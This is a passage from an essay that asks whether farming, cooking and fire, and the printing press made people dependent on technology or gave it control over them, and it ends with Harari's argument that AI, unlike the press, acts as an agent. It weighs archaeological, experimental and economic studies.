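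Wood and colleagues (1992) raised a related problem in *The Osteological Paradox*. Lesions take time to form, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone who lived with an illness for years, while someone who died of the same illness in a week has none. More lesions can therefore mean worse health or better survival.

Height avoids some of these problems, though it depends on ancestry as well as on childhood food and disease. *An Integrative Skeletal and Paleogenomic Analysis of Stature Variation* (Marciniak et al., 2022) tried to separate these influences by comparing the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to these predictions, people from the Neolithic, when farming spread across Europe, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the people before them. The gap shrank to 2.8 cm after a further adjustment for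 ancestry, and a difference that size could easily be chance in a sample this small (P = 0.12).

*Long-Term Trends in Human Body Size* (Stock et al., 2023) used a much larger sample of more than 3,500 skeletons. Height stayed roughly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops gradually, and in some other regions it began to fall before farming arrived. Together with the lesions, these findings make it likely that farming harmed many early farmers, but the harm varied a lot by place and was not universal.

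The evidence on population is clearer over the long run. Scott cites an estimate that world population was about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE and more than 100 million by the start of the Common Era. These figures are informed guesses, but they imply that growth rose from roughly 0.004% a year before 5000 BCE to 0.06% after. Scott attributes the slow early growth to epidemics caused by crowding people together with their animals.

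A population can become less healthy and still grow faster if births increase more than deaths. A woman who has a child every four years for 20 years has five children, and if 45% of them survive to adulthood, she leaves 2.25 adults on average. If she instead has a child every two and a half years, she has eight, and she leaves 2.8 adults even if only 35% survive.

So farming could make the average life worse and still make humanity stronger. Stored grain fed more people, who could clear forests, wipe out predators and support soldiers and scribes. Humanity gained more control over the rest of nature, but many people became sicker and, in the early states, less free. Farmers came under the control of other people. Scott argues that grain suited tax collectors because it ripens above ground at a predictable time, so officials can see, measure and remove it.

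### Whether wheat can be in charge

Harari's critics can easily reply that wheat has no aims, and that people chose to gather it, sow it and clear land for it.

The point about aims is true but changes little, because selection doesn't require aims. In the barley example, people did all the selecting but didn't decide the result. This seriously complicates any claim that people control what they breed (including AI, if people breed it), since a lineage can evolve under human selection towards something no human chose.

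A series of sensible choices can leave a whole society in a position that nobody chose. Imagine a valley that can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. One family plants a little barley as insurance against a bad year, and its neighbours copy it. Each extra child is welcome, and each new field feeds the children already born. Several generations later, the valley holds 1,000 people, who can't all go back to foraging even if they dislike farming, because 900 of them would starve.

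Economists call this lock-in, where early choices make later ones harder to reverse. Rivalry strengthens it, much as in Butler's argument about manufacturers. A band that keeps foraging for the sake of its health and leisure may be right about both and still lose its land to more numerous farmers. Its members can then farm, move somewhere worse or die. Farming can spread this way even if most people in every band would have preferred a world without it.

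Lock-in is a form of dependence, but it doesn't show that wheat controlled people. Wheat gained enormously in numbers and range, but so have chickens, and their position is not enviable, even though more than 20 billion are alive at any time. Farmers could also replace wheat where other crops grew better. In the twentieth century, breeders shortened wheat's stems so that it could carry heavier ears without falling over.

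Harari is therefore right about the dependence but wrong about who domesticated whom, at least if domestication means selection for traits that somebody wants. Most of the evidence for the view that people serve what they make likewise shows dependence without control by the technology. People work harder for a technology than they would like and lose the ability to give it up, but other people, or nobody in particular, decide what happens next.

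The Erewhonians in Samuel Butler's novel destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years. They could survive this because they still had farms. People today could not give up farming, because foraging fed perhaps 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and more than 8 billion are alive now.

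## Cooking: more energy, larger brains and dependence on fire

Farming made people dependent on crops by raising their numbers beyond what wild food could support. Cooking may have created a deeper dependence much earlier, by changing the human body. In *Catching Fire* (2009), the Harvard primatologist Richard Wrangham argued that cooked food gave human ancestors the energy to grow larger brains. If he is right, an early technology helped produce the brain that people use to control all their other tools.

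### From heat to a larger brain

Wrangham's argument starts with digestion. Raw starch comes in tightly packed granules that enzymes break down slowly, but moist heat makes the granules swell and burst. Heat also unfolds proteins, so enzymes can cut them up more easily, and softens the tissue that holds meat together. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking*, a 2025 paper that disputes Wrangham's account of early fire, cites estimates that cooking plant food makes its starch 14–23% more digestible, its protein about 13% more and its fat about 4% more.

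Soft food takes less time to chew, which leaves more of the day for other things, and a smaller gut can digest it. Wrangham concludes that the spare energy went to the brain. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, compared with about 9% in other primates.

The anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler linked gut size to brain size in their expensive-tissue hypothesis, proposed in 1995. People use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of their size, even though their brains are much larger, so Aiello and Wheeler looked for another organ that had shrunk to compensate. They settled on the gut, which also uses a lot of energy and is smaller in humans than expected for a primate of this size. Carmody and Wrangham quote Aiello and Wheeler's description of cooking as "a technological way of externalizing part of the digestive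 process". Cooking fires can therefore be seen as a sort of external stomach, which is similar to how Butler saw the railway train as a sort of external foot.

Later research has weakened the case for the expensive-tissue hypothesis. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011), in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size*, tested it on 100 mammal species, including 23 primates. They excluded body fat from each animal's weight because fat adds weight without requiring bigger organs. Species with relatively large brains did not tend to have smaller guts, hearts, lungs, kidneys, spleens or livers. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, a later paper on brain development, concludes that none of the three main explanations of how mammals meet the energy needs of large brains works for every group of mammals.

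So mammals do not, as a general rule, offset larger brains with smaller guts, though human ancestors might still have done so. Wrangham's argument can also hold without this trade-off. An animal on a fixed energy budget has to use less energy elsewhere to support a bigger brain, but one that gets more energy from its food can use the extra.

### Mice on raw and cooked food

Wrangham needed evidence that cooking increases the energy an animal gets from food, particularly from meat, which nobody had properly tested. In *Energetic consequences of thermal and nonthermal food processing*, Carmody, Weintraub and Wrangham (2011) tested this on mice, feeding one group meat and another sweet potato. Each group got its food in four forms: raw and whole, raw and pounded, cooked and whole, and cooked and pounded (Harvard Gazette, *Why cooking counts*, 2011). Each diet lasted four days and was followed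 by a six-day break, so the experiment took 40 days. The researchers weighed the mice and tracked how much they ate and how far they ran on a wheel.

KNAU (2011), an Arizona radio station, reported that mice fed raw sweet potato lost 10–15% of their body weight in four days, while mice fed cooked sweet potato kept their weight. All the mice on meat lost weight, because mammals do badly on almost pure protein, but they lost less when the meat was cooked. Discover's *Make Mine Well-Done (with a Side of Calories)* reports that they also ate less of the cooked meat. The difference in weight therefore probably understates the benefit of cooking. Cooking helped more than pounding for both foods, and hungry mice strongly preferred cooked food.

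Later experiments gave consistent results for starch but conflicting results for meat. The same group repeated its result in *Genetic Evidence of Human Adaptation to a Cooked Diet*, where mice with unlimited cooked food ate fewer calories than mice with unlimited raw food but kept their weight better. *Cooking increases net energy gain from a lipid-rich food* reports a similar benefit for peanuts, whose fat is easier to digest once heat has damaged the cell walls and protein coats that shield it. But when Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016) followed the 2011 procedure with raw and roasted beef, they found no gain from roasting (*Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*).

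A conference abstract, *Cooking and the net energy value of meat*, also reports that young mice gained 9.7 g in 40 days on cooked steak and 9.6 g on raw steak. This result proves little by itself, because the mice could eat as much as they liked and so could have made up for less nourishing food by eating more.

Meat cooked over a campfire also loses fat, which the mouse experiments deliberately prevented. The energy gain from cooking is therefore well established for starchy food but doubtful for meat, so how much cooking helped early humans depends on what they ate.

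### Feeding hours and neurons

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, approached the question from the other end and asked how long a primate would have to eat raw food to support a human brain. A body of mass *M* kilograms needs about 70 × *M*⁰·⁷⁵ kilocalories a day, and a brain needs about 6 kilocalories a day for each billion neurons. From the feeding times of 11 primate species, they estimated that an animal on raw food takes in about 25.35 × *M*⁰·⁵²⁶ kilocalories for each hour it spends feeding. With *N* billion neurons, it must therefore feed for

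hours per day = (70 × *M*⁰·⁷⁵ + 6 × *N*) ÷ (25.35 × *M*⁰·⁵²⁶)

A 124.7 kg gorilla with about 33.4 billion neurons needs about 2,610 kilocalories a day for its body and 200 for its brain. It takes in about 321 kilocalories an hour, so it has to feed for 8.8 hours a day. A 70 kg human with 86 billion neurons needs less in total, about 1,690 kilocalories for the body and 516 for the brain. But smaller primates take in energy more slowly, and at about 237 kilocalories an hour the human would have to feed for 9.3 hours a day. The human's 53 billion extra neurons account for about an hour and 20 minutes of this.

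Gorillas feed for nearly 8 hours a day on average and up to 10 in bad conditions, and they rest less to make up for feeding time lost to heavy rain. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel treat about 8 hours a day as the most a large primate can sustain. They estimate that *Homo habilis* and earlier hominins needed to feed for about 7.5 hours or less, *Homo erectus* for more than 8, and Neanderthals and modern humans for more than 9. They conclude that *Homo erectus* probably overcame the limit by cooking.

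But the gap is not very large, since food would only have to yield 17% more energy per hour to bring the human's 9.3 hours down to 8. Cooked starch might do this, but so might richer food, such as marrow or fatty meat. National Geographic raised a similar objection when the paper came out, and added that gorillas need long feeding hours partly because they eat so many leaves. The calculation is good evidence that human ancestors improved their diet somehow, but much weaker evidence that they did it by cooking.

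Cornélio and colleagues built a rival model in which the energy an animal gets per hour doesn't depend on its size. If a 70 kg human gets 500 kilocalories an hour, their formula gives about 6 hours of foraging a day, even for a more active body that burns more energy. They present this as a refutation of the original model, but 500 kilocalories is about twice what that model gives a primate of that size on raw food, so they have assumed the better diet it was meant to explain. They do make it plausible that hunting could have provided that diet, since meat and fat contain far more energy than leaves.

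### When brains grew and when fires burned

If cooking paid for larger brains, people should have been cooking when brains grew. Cornélio and colleagues collected estimates of brain volume from fossils, including these:

| Hominin | Lived (million years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.7–3.0 | 375–550 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.4 | 510–650 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 1.9–1.0 | 800–880 |
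| *Homo erectus* | 1.8–0.3 | 850–1,200 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.65–0.2 | 1,100–1,370 |
| *Homo sapiens* | from about 0.2 | 1,250–1,400 |

The evidence for fire is much patchier. Kenyan sites such as Koobi Fora and Chesowanja have burnt material from about 1.5 million years ago, but these sites are in the open, so lightning could have started the fires.

Wonderwerk Cave in South Africa is more convincing because the burning happened about 30 metres from the entrance, too deep for a wildfire to reach. Our World in Data's date for the control of fire, about 1 million years ago, comes from burnt bone and plant ash in this cave. In *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave*, Marin-Monfort, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found burning in an older layer, between 1.07 and 1.79 million years old. They studied the bones of small animals that owls had eaten and coughed up.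 Burnt bones, unlike unburnt ones, glow under blue light when viewed through a red filter. All 32 of the white and grey bones from the older layer glowed, and infrared measurements confirmed that they had burned.

The owls' prey is not evidence of what humans ate, and Marin-Monfort and colleagues report no evidence of cooking in the cave. They think that hominins, probably *Homo erectus*, carried in fire from wildfires outside and kept it going until it burned out. This would be limited control of fire at most.

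Gesher Benot Ya'aqov, a lakeside site in Israel about 780,000 years old, is the oldest site where Cornélio and colleagues rate the evidence for human control of fire as strong. People there seem to have repeatedly used the same spots for fires, and the remains include burnt nuts. *Man the Fat Hunter*, a paper on the disappearance of *Homo erectus* from the region, accepts this evidence but treats the site as an exception, and dates the regular use of fire to about 400,000 years ago.

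The earliest evidence that people could make fire also dates from about then. *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch of reddened earth about half a metre across at Barnham in Suffolk, England, with four heat-shattered handaxes close by. The patch's magnetic properties best match samples heated 12 or more times for four hours each, which suggests that people kept returning to the same hearth. The researchers also found two fragments of iron pyrite, a mineral that sparks when struck against flint. Before this discovery, the oldest direct evidence of fire-making was wear on Neanderthal handaxes from France, about 50,000 years old.

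The case for fire-making at Barnham depends on how rare pyrite is there. None of the more than 121,000 stones recorded from 26 sites in the region was pyrite, so people probably brought the two pyrite fragments found at Barnham from elsewhere. However, neither fragment lay in the hearth; one was among heated flints about 45 metres away, and the other was on the surface of the ancient soil and may have moved. Pyrite also decays in air and water, which could partly explain why the gravels contain none. The evidence for a hearth is therefore stronger than the evidence that its users could light it themselves.

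These dates fit poorly with Wrangham's hypothesis. Brains had begun to grow before the oldest plausible traces of fire, and early *Homo erectus* already had nearly twice the brain volume of a chimpanzee about 1.8 million years ago. A 2011 survey of Europe by the archaeologists Wil Roebroeks and Paola Villa found no good evidence of fire use there until 300,000–400,000 years ago, although many had assumed that nobody could live there without it. Cornélio and colleagues add that brain volume grew steadily across the whole period, with no sign of a jump when fire appeared.

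Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly reply that traces of fire rarely survive at open sites. At Barnham, wind and rain have probably removed the ash and most of the charcoal, and the soil has dissolved any burnt bone. But a cave can preserve traces of burning for over a million years, as Wonderwerk does, so if early *Homo erectus* had cooked every day, more caves should contain such traces.

They could also argue that people used fire occasionally long before they used it regularly. *The discovery of fire by humans* (Gowlett, 2016) describes the discovery as a set of long processes, which may have begun with hominins following wildfires to catch fleeing animals, as hawks still do. This is plausible, but it doesn't support the claim about energy, because a large brain needs its 500 kilocalories every day and occasional cooking after a lightning strike can't supply them.

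Wrangham's best evidence for early cooking comes from anatomy. *Burn Selection*, a 2026 paper on how burns may have shaped human evolution, notes that jaws and teeth were getting smaller by about 1.5 million years ago, perhaps because food was softer. But people can also soften food by slicing and pounding it. Our World in Data mentions bones about 3.4 million years old with marks from stone tools used to cut off meat and break the bone for marrow. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* (2023) proposes fermented food as another source of energy, and points out that managing a fire already takes considerable planning. Larger brains may therefore have led to the use of fire as well as resulted from it.

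Cooking probably didn't start the growth of the human brain, but it may well have supported the later part of that growth. Davis and colleagues note that brains grew towards their modern size between about 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, when fire became common.

### Power over other animals, and the price

Fire changed humanity's position among other species even if it had little to do with brains. It kept predators away at night and let people live in colder places. *A bioenergetic approach* argues that early humans valued it mainly for protecting and preserving the meat of large animals, which would have been worth far more than the extra energy from cooking. Later, people used fire to make birch tar, a glue that could fix stone points to spears, and later still to make pottery and metal. No other animal makes fire, so none could use it against humans.

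This power had limits for a long time. Some researchers have suggested that modern humans spread so successfully partly because they burned whole landscapes to suit their needs. Daniau, d'Errico and Sánchez Goñi (2010), in *Testing the Hypothesis of Fire Use for Ecosystem Management*, looked for evidence of this in tiny pieces of charcoal from the seabed off Iberia and France, dating from 70,000 to 10,000 years ago. They found that the amount of burning varied with the climate and showed no major change when modern humans arrived in Europe.

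People who couldn't light a fire had to wait for lightning to start one, carry it home and feed it day and night, which took time from hunting and gathering. Learning to make fire reduced this work, because people could let a fire go out and light another where they wanted it. They no longer depended on any particular fire, but the convenience probably made them more dependent on fire in general.

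Human bodies now seem to depend on cooking too. SkeptVet's *Cooking increases the caloric value of meat and starches* (2011), a blog post by a vet, says that Wrangham's book cites studies in which people who ate only raw food were chronically undernourished. Modern raw-food eaters have shops, blenders and crops bred to be easy to eat, so foragers without fire would have a much harder time. Carmody's *Energetic Consequences of Thermal and Non-Thermal Food Processing* (2012) suggests more cautiously that humans may have to process their food. Processing includes pounding as well as cooking, so this claim leaves open whether people could manage without fire if they pounded their food enough.

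People could depend on cooked food even if cooking had nothing to do with the growth of the brain. Carmody and Wrangham (2009) argue that people have probably cooked for more than 250,000 years, long enough for the body to adapt. A gut that has adapted to cooked food needs cooked food. This dependence is also harder to reverse than dependence on farming. If most people disappeared, the survivors could go back to foraging, but they would still need to cook because they would still have small teeth and short guts.

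None of this put fire in charge, since people still decide when to light it, what to cook and when to put it out.

### Why fire doesn't improve by itself

People do lose control of particular fires, and a spark that lands in dry grass can start another fire without anyone's help. Fire is therefore a clear exception to the idea that past technologies needed people to run and reproduce them. It existed long before humans and would continue without them. Yet fire has not become a rival to humanity, so not needing people is not enough to make a technology a rival.

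Fire has never become a rival because it lacks heredity, one of the three conditions for natural selection. Fires vary, and some spread faster than others. But how a new fire burns depends on its fuel, the air and the weather, not on the fire that started it, so a candle lit from a forest fire burns like any other candle.

Suppose one fire in ten is fierce and starts four new fires before it burns out, while each of the others starts one. If new fires inherited fierceness, the ratio of fierce fires to mild ones would go from 1:9 to 4:9, then 16:9, then 64:9, and 88% of fires would be fierce after three rounds. Because they don't inherit it, the share stays at one in ten as long as the landscape and weather stay the same. Barley with tough ears, by contrast, became more common with every harvest because its seeds grew into plants that also had tough ears.

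Fire can do terrible damage, but it can't evolve to become more destructive. Water and firebreaks work as well against it now as they ever did. Bacteria, by contrast, inherit changes, and many have become resistant to antibiotics within a few decades of the drugs' introduction.

People have made fire far more useful since Barnham with kilns, furnaces and engines, but all the improvements are in human knowledge and equipment, which people pass on, change and choose between. Fire that escapes from a blast furnace carries none of the furnace's design with it. A machine that could copy itself would copy its whole design, and if its copies also kept any changes, such machines could improve in a way that fire never has.

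## Printing: cheap copies of ideas and who gained from them

A fire passes nothing of its own character on to the fires it starts, but a copied text passes on nearly everything, including its mistakes. European scribes did this copying by hand until about 1450, when Johannes Gutenberg, a goldsmith in the German city of Mainz, began to print with movable type. A printer could arrange his small metal letters into a page, print it hundreds of times, and then take the letters apart and reuse them for the next page. (Chinese printers had used carved wooden blocks for centuries, and movable type since about 1040.)

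### More books at lower prices

A scribe who makes a second copy has to do all the work again. A printer sets the type once, so the cost of each copy falls as the print run grows:

cost per copy = cost of setting the type ÷ number of copies + cost of paper and presswork for one copy

According to Our World in Data, a medieval copyist wrote about 3,000 words of plain text a day. It also reports that in 1483 the Ripoli Press in Florence charged three florins to produce 1,025 copies of Plato's *Dialogues*, while a scribe would have charged one florin for a single copy, or about 340 times as much per copy.

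The prices readers paid fell much less. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that book prices fell by two thirds between 1450 and 1500. Besides copying, the price had to cover paper, unsold copies and transport from the printer. Insuring and transporting 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

The number of books still rose enormously. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates book output in western Europe over thirteen centuries. The figures below come from its table, as reproduced in *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* by the Wikimedia contributor Tentotwo (2011).

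| Century | Manuscripts (millions) | Printed books (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 13th | 1.8 | none |
| 14th | 2.7 | none |
| 15th | 5.0 | 12.6 |
| 16th | no estimate | 217 |
| 17th | no estimate | 532 |
| 18th | no estimate | 984 |

The manuscript figures are unreliable because Buringh and Van Zanden derived them by applying many corrections to a sample of surviving manuscripts. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* calls the results "extremely non-robust". The printed figures are probably too low, because they leave out pamphlets and make no allowance for books lost without trace. Other estimates of fifteenth-century printing, collected in *A Census of Print Runs for Fifteenth-Century Books*, range from 10 million to 20 million items. But output in the sixteenth century was about 12 times that of the fifteenth, manuscripts included, and errors of this size are too small to account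 for that increase.

Manuscript production nearly doubled in the fifteenth century, so Gutenberg was supplying a demand that already existed. Buringh and Van Zanden attribute most of that demand to universities and lay readers.

### Eisenstein and Johns on whether print can be trusted

Suppose a scribe makes 50 new mistakes in every copy and corrects none. After ten successive copies, the text contains about 500 mistakes, and no two copies have the same set of mistakes. A printer who makes 50 mistakes repeats the same 50 in a thousand copies. This can embarrass the printer, as it did in 1631 when London printers left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. But when every reader has the same mistake on the same page, one reader can report it and the printer can correct it for everyone in the next edition.

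The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that scholars before print spent much of their effort preserving knowledge, and that print freed them to add to it. One of her cases is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe. As a teenager in 1563, he watched Jupiter and Saturn pass each other and compared the date with two sets of printed tables. The older tables were wrong by about a month and those based on Copernicus by several days. He could see that both needed replacing because he had both to compare, as few astronomers before print could have.

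Eisenstein also thought that print preserved texts by multiplying them. The survival of the earliest printed books bears this out. According to Bibliopolis' *The survival chance of books*, about 97% of the 17 million copies printed before 1501 have disappeared, but at most 5% of the editions have. If each copy independently has a 3% chance of surviving, the chance that an entire edition of *n* copies disappears is

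0.97ⁿ

If each copy of a text has a 97% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing every copy is 97% for a single manuscript, about 5% for 100 printed copies, and less than one in a million for 500. Real copies don't survive independently, since a fire can burn a whole warehouse, and editions that left no trace are hard to count. Even so, a text was far safer in several hundred copies than in one.

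Adrian Johns, another historian of books, objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that Eisenstein had credited the printing press with a reliability that people achieved. Early printed books were often unreliable. Pirates reprinted popular works carelessly, and printers corrected pages in the middle of a run, then bound corrected and uncorrected sheets together. Johns notes that no two copies of Shakespeare's First Folio were identical. A reader in seventeenth-century London could not assume that a book's named author had written it or approved the text.

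Johns argued that people had to build this trust. The Stationers' Company, the guild of the London book trade, kept a register of who had the right to print what, and searched printing houses for pirated work. Authors learned which printers were honest. Johns treats Tycho as an example of how little a press guaranteed, because Tycho went to the trouble of setting up his own press and paper mill on the island where he had his observatory. When Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the astronomer John Flamsteed's observations in 1712 without his consent, Flamsteed got hold of most of the copies and burned them.

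Eisenstein replied in the *American Historical Review* in 2002, arguing mainly that Johns had chosen the wrong comparison. Her claim was about the change from scribes to printers, not about whether printed books in Restoration London were as reliable as modern ones. Johns's evidence begins when printing was already two centuries old and people had long taken its benefits for granted. She had also written in 1979 that the press was "an agent, not the agent" of change, so she had never denied that people mattered.

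Eisenstein seems right about copying and Johns about trust. A press could make a thousand copies that matched one another much more closely than scribes' copies did, whether the edition was authorized or pirated. That consistency didn't make the text correct. Print made checking far more worthwhile, since a correction could reach every later reader, but somebody still had to do it.

### Cities that had a press early

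A printer looking for a place to settle wanted a rich backer and a steady market for books. Early presses may therefore have gone to cities that would have prospered anyway, in which case those cities' later growth would be weak evidence of printing's effect.

Dittmar addressed this problem with data on European cities, 205 of which had a press by 1500. He compared these with cities similar in size, location, political institutions and whether they had a university. The cities with presses grew about 21% more between 1500 and 1600. They had not grown statistically significantly faster between 1400 and 1500, when most of them had no press or had only just acquired one. This makes it less likely that printers simply chose cities that were already growing faster, although they might still have spotted promise that hadn't yet shown up in the population.

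He then used each city's distance from Mainz as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a city gets a press but has no other influence on its growth. Casting type needed a precise alloy of lead, tin and antimony, and printers kept the recipe secret. Almost all the early printers were Germans who had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with their apprentices, and they travelled outward from Mainz. A city's distance from Mainz therefore affected its chance of getting a press somewhat as a random draw would.

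Dittmar's figures imply that a city twice as far from Mainz was about 4 percentage points less likely to have a press by 1500, and grew about 2% less over the next century. If distance mattered only because of presses, then dividing one number by the other gives the effect of a press:

2% less growth ÷ 0.04 fewer presses per city ≈ 50%

The proper calculation, which uses logarithms and unrounded figures, gives 78%. This estimate is very uncertain, since Dittmar's standard error implies a 95% range from about 1% to more than 200%.

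Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts that distance from Mainz worked like a fair lottery. Neighbouring cities tend to be alike in many ways, so distance from almost any place will correlate with many other things. In Zhao's simulations, distance from a given place often appeared to predict the spread of a technology that had started somewhere else or had no centre. Dittmar had tried to rule this out by repeating his analysis with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and he found a significant effect only for Mainz. But four of those five estimates were so imprecise that almost any effect would have failed to reach significance.

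Dittmar has a partial defence because type-casting was a secret skill. It spread with craftsmen, so its spread should have depended more on distance than that of ideas, which could be sent by letter. Still, the 21% estimate from comparing similar cities is probably the safer guide to the size of the effect.

Ports account for most of the advantage. In a smaller sample of 202 cities, ports with early presses grew several times as much as other ports, though only 16 ports had early presses. Inland cities gained little or nothing measurable from them. Dittmar attributes this to printers selling what merchants needed. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, addresses young men "who look forward to mercantile pursuits", and hundreds of similar handbooks taught readers to convert currencies, calculate interest and keep accounts. Some poorer people benefited too.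 Thomas Platter, who wandered penniless across Europe and began school at 18, worked as a rope maker to pay for books and became a schoolmaster, professor and printer.

Printing could have benefited some cities without benefiting Europe as a whole. Deaths outnumbered births in cities at the time, so cities grew by attracting migrants, and those with a press may have drawn migrants from those without one. Dittmar assumes that this effect was small. If it was large, printing moved more prosperity between cities than it created, which would fit with other economists finding no sign that the press raised Europe's overall productivity.

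### Presses and the Reformation

Printing also changed who held power. In 1517 Martin Luther, a professor in the small Saxon town of Wittenberg, attacked the Church's sale of indulgences, which were certificates meant to reduce punishment for sins. Luther wrote 30 publications between then and 1520, which sold more than 300,000 copies, according to *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin, 2012). Earlier critics had made similar complaints without splitting the Church.

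Cities with many literate citizens might have welcomed both a printer and a reformer, so Rubin also used distance from Mainz as an instrument to test whether presses caused cities to become Protestant. He estimated that having a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect fell to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600. The summary of the published version, Rubin (2014), gives only the 1600 figure, as a minimum. Rubin thinks the effect weakened because politics mattered more once the movement had begun, and because by then printing had spread to many more places.

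Zhao's doubts about the instrument apply here too. She also found that Luther pamphlets printed in more than one city came out, on average, only about a month later in places more than 400 km from Wittenberg than in places nearby. If his ideas crossed Germany that quickly, it isn't obvious why a city needed its own press to become Protestant. The pamphlets probably travelled fast because local printers reprinted them. Carting books was expensive, so a Strasbourg printer who wanted to sell something from Wittenberg usually set it in type again.

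In Rubin's account, cities converted mainly through the actions of preachers and city councils. Preachers read the pamphlets and passed the message on to their congregations, many of whom couldn't read. Councils then decided whether to adopt the reform, and some of their members wanted Church property. So the press probably helped the Reformation, but how much is very uncertain.

### Scribes, censors and the Church

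The most obvious losers were scribes. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, writes that the press "effectively ended that 4500 year old profession". This is true of copying whole books for sale, which had become rare by the sixteenth century, but exaggerated for writing by hand in general. Courts and merchants still needed clerks, and Rubin cites Johns's argument that scribal culture lasted well over a century after Gutenberg.

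Some scribes became printers. Peter Schöffer, who had worked as a copyist in Paris, became Gutenberg's assistant and then one of the most successful printers in Mainz. Others objected to printing. The German abbot Johannes Trithemius wrote *In Praise of Scribes* in 1492 to urge monks to keep copying by hand, partly because parchment lasts longer than paper, though he then had the book printed.

The Church's loss was greater and much harder to foresee. It had been one of the printers' best early customers, ordering prayer books, papal decrees and large numbers of the indulgences that Luther would attack. It also had little reason to worry about control at first. The trade fell outside guild rules and was lightly regulated, according to an LSE blog post on the economics of early printing.

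By the time the authorities tried to control printing, the number of copies made texts hard to destroy. A censor who finds and burns 97% of all copies will probably destroy a work that exists in five manuscripts, but will leave about 30 copies of a book with a print run of a thousand. Popes issued lists of forbidden books from 1559, and many governments made printers apply for licences. These measures made dissent dangerous but did not end it, because a printer across the border could supply books that a local one was afraid to print.

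The press displaced scribes from their trade and, in much of northern Europe, the Catholic hierarchy from its hold over what Christians read. In both cases, other people took their place. Readers bought from printers instead of scribes, and princes and city councils gained much of the authority that bishops lost.

### The witch-hunters' handbook

Cheap copying spread whatever people would pay for. In 1485 the bishop of Brixen stopped a witch trial in Innsbruck and told the Dominican inquisitor conducting it, Heinrich Kramer, whom he regarded as a nuisance, to leave. Kramer then wrote the *Malleus Maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), which a printer in Speyer issued by early 1487. It described witchcraft as a conspiracy with the Devil, carried out mainly by women. Through the printed book, Kramer could now instruct judges all over Europe in how to interrogate and convict suspects.

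The best quantitative study of the influence of the *Malleus* is probably *Ideational diffusion and the great witch hunt in Central Europe* (2024) by the sociologists Kerice Doten-Snitker, Steven Pfaff and Yuan Hsiao. They compared the dates of witch trials in 553 central European cities between 1400 and 1679 with the publication of witch-hunting manuals and with trials in nearby cities. Trials became more common after new editions of the *Malleus*, and cities were more likely to begin them if their neighbours had. This suggests that cities took the theory from the book and learned how to act on it from neighbouring courts.

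The timing could also reflect demand, because printers would be keener to reissue a witch-hunting manual when people were already worried about witches. The worst persecution also came roughly a century after Kramer wrote, which is hard to explain by his book alone. The economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ give a different explanation in *Witch Trials* (2018), based on records of more than 43,000 people tried across Europe. They argue that Catholic and Protestant churches prosecuted witches to compete for followers, and that trials were therefore concentrated where both churches sought the same followers. The explanations are compatible, because if the press helped to split the Church, it may have contributed to witch-hunting through that rivalry as well as through Kramer's book.

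Courts executed perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft in all. The judges who sentenced them could have ignored the *Malleus*, as the bishop of Brixen had ignored its author.

### Copying without writing or choosing

Printed texts meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and selection. The press greatly improved inheritance, while people supplied the variation and did the selecting. Authors and editors wrote the new versions, apart from changes caused by typesetters' mistakes. Printers chose which texts to print, and readers, by buying them, determined which sold well enough to reprint.

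This didn't mean that anyone chose the overall result. A printer who turned down a popular book because he disliked it could lose the business to a competitor, much as Butler's manufacturer would if he kept his old looms. The popes who ordered printed indulgences didn't want the Reformation. But each step depended on someone who could have read the text and refused, and sometimes people did.

The press also did not make or improve presses. It could print instructions for casting type, but the first known to be published appeared in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia* in 1540, some 90 years after Gutenberg, and a craftsman still had to follow them. Dittmar notes that printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. By Buringh and Van Zanden's estimates, presses produced about 1.7 billion books in those three centuries. The copying refined the books' contents a great deal but left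 the press much as it was, because printing reproduces only the words set in type.

### Harari's contrast with AI

Yuval Noah Harari, who claimed in *Sapiens* that wheat domesticated people, uses the press in *Nexus* (2024) to argue that AI is different in kind. He is no enthusiast for printing. He points out that the *Malleus* was a bestseller while the 400 copies of Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543) failed to sell out, and concludes that science needed institutions for correcting errors more than it needed presses. (The historian Owen Gingerich examined about 600 surviving copies of the first two editions and found notes by many of the leading astronomers of the time, so the book had reached the readers who mattered.)

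But Harari considers the press a tool, because it could not write a book or decide which one to copy. When a book did harm, people had written it, printed it, read it and acted on it. He argues that AI is an agent because it can make decisions and create ideas by itself, and because computers can pass information to one another and act on it with no person in between. His main example is Myanmar in 2016–17, where Facebook's algorithms promoted posts that stirred up hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. People wrote the posts, but the algorithms chose which ones millions of users would see, as an editor does at a newspaper.

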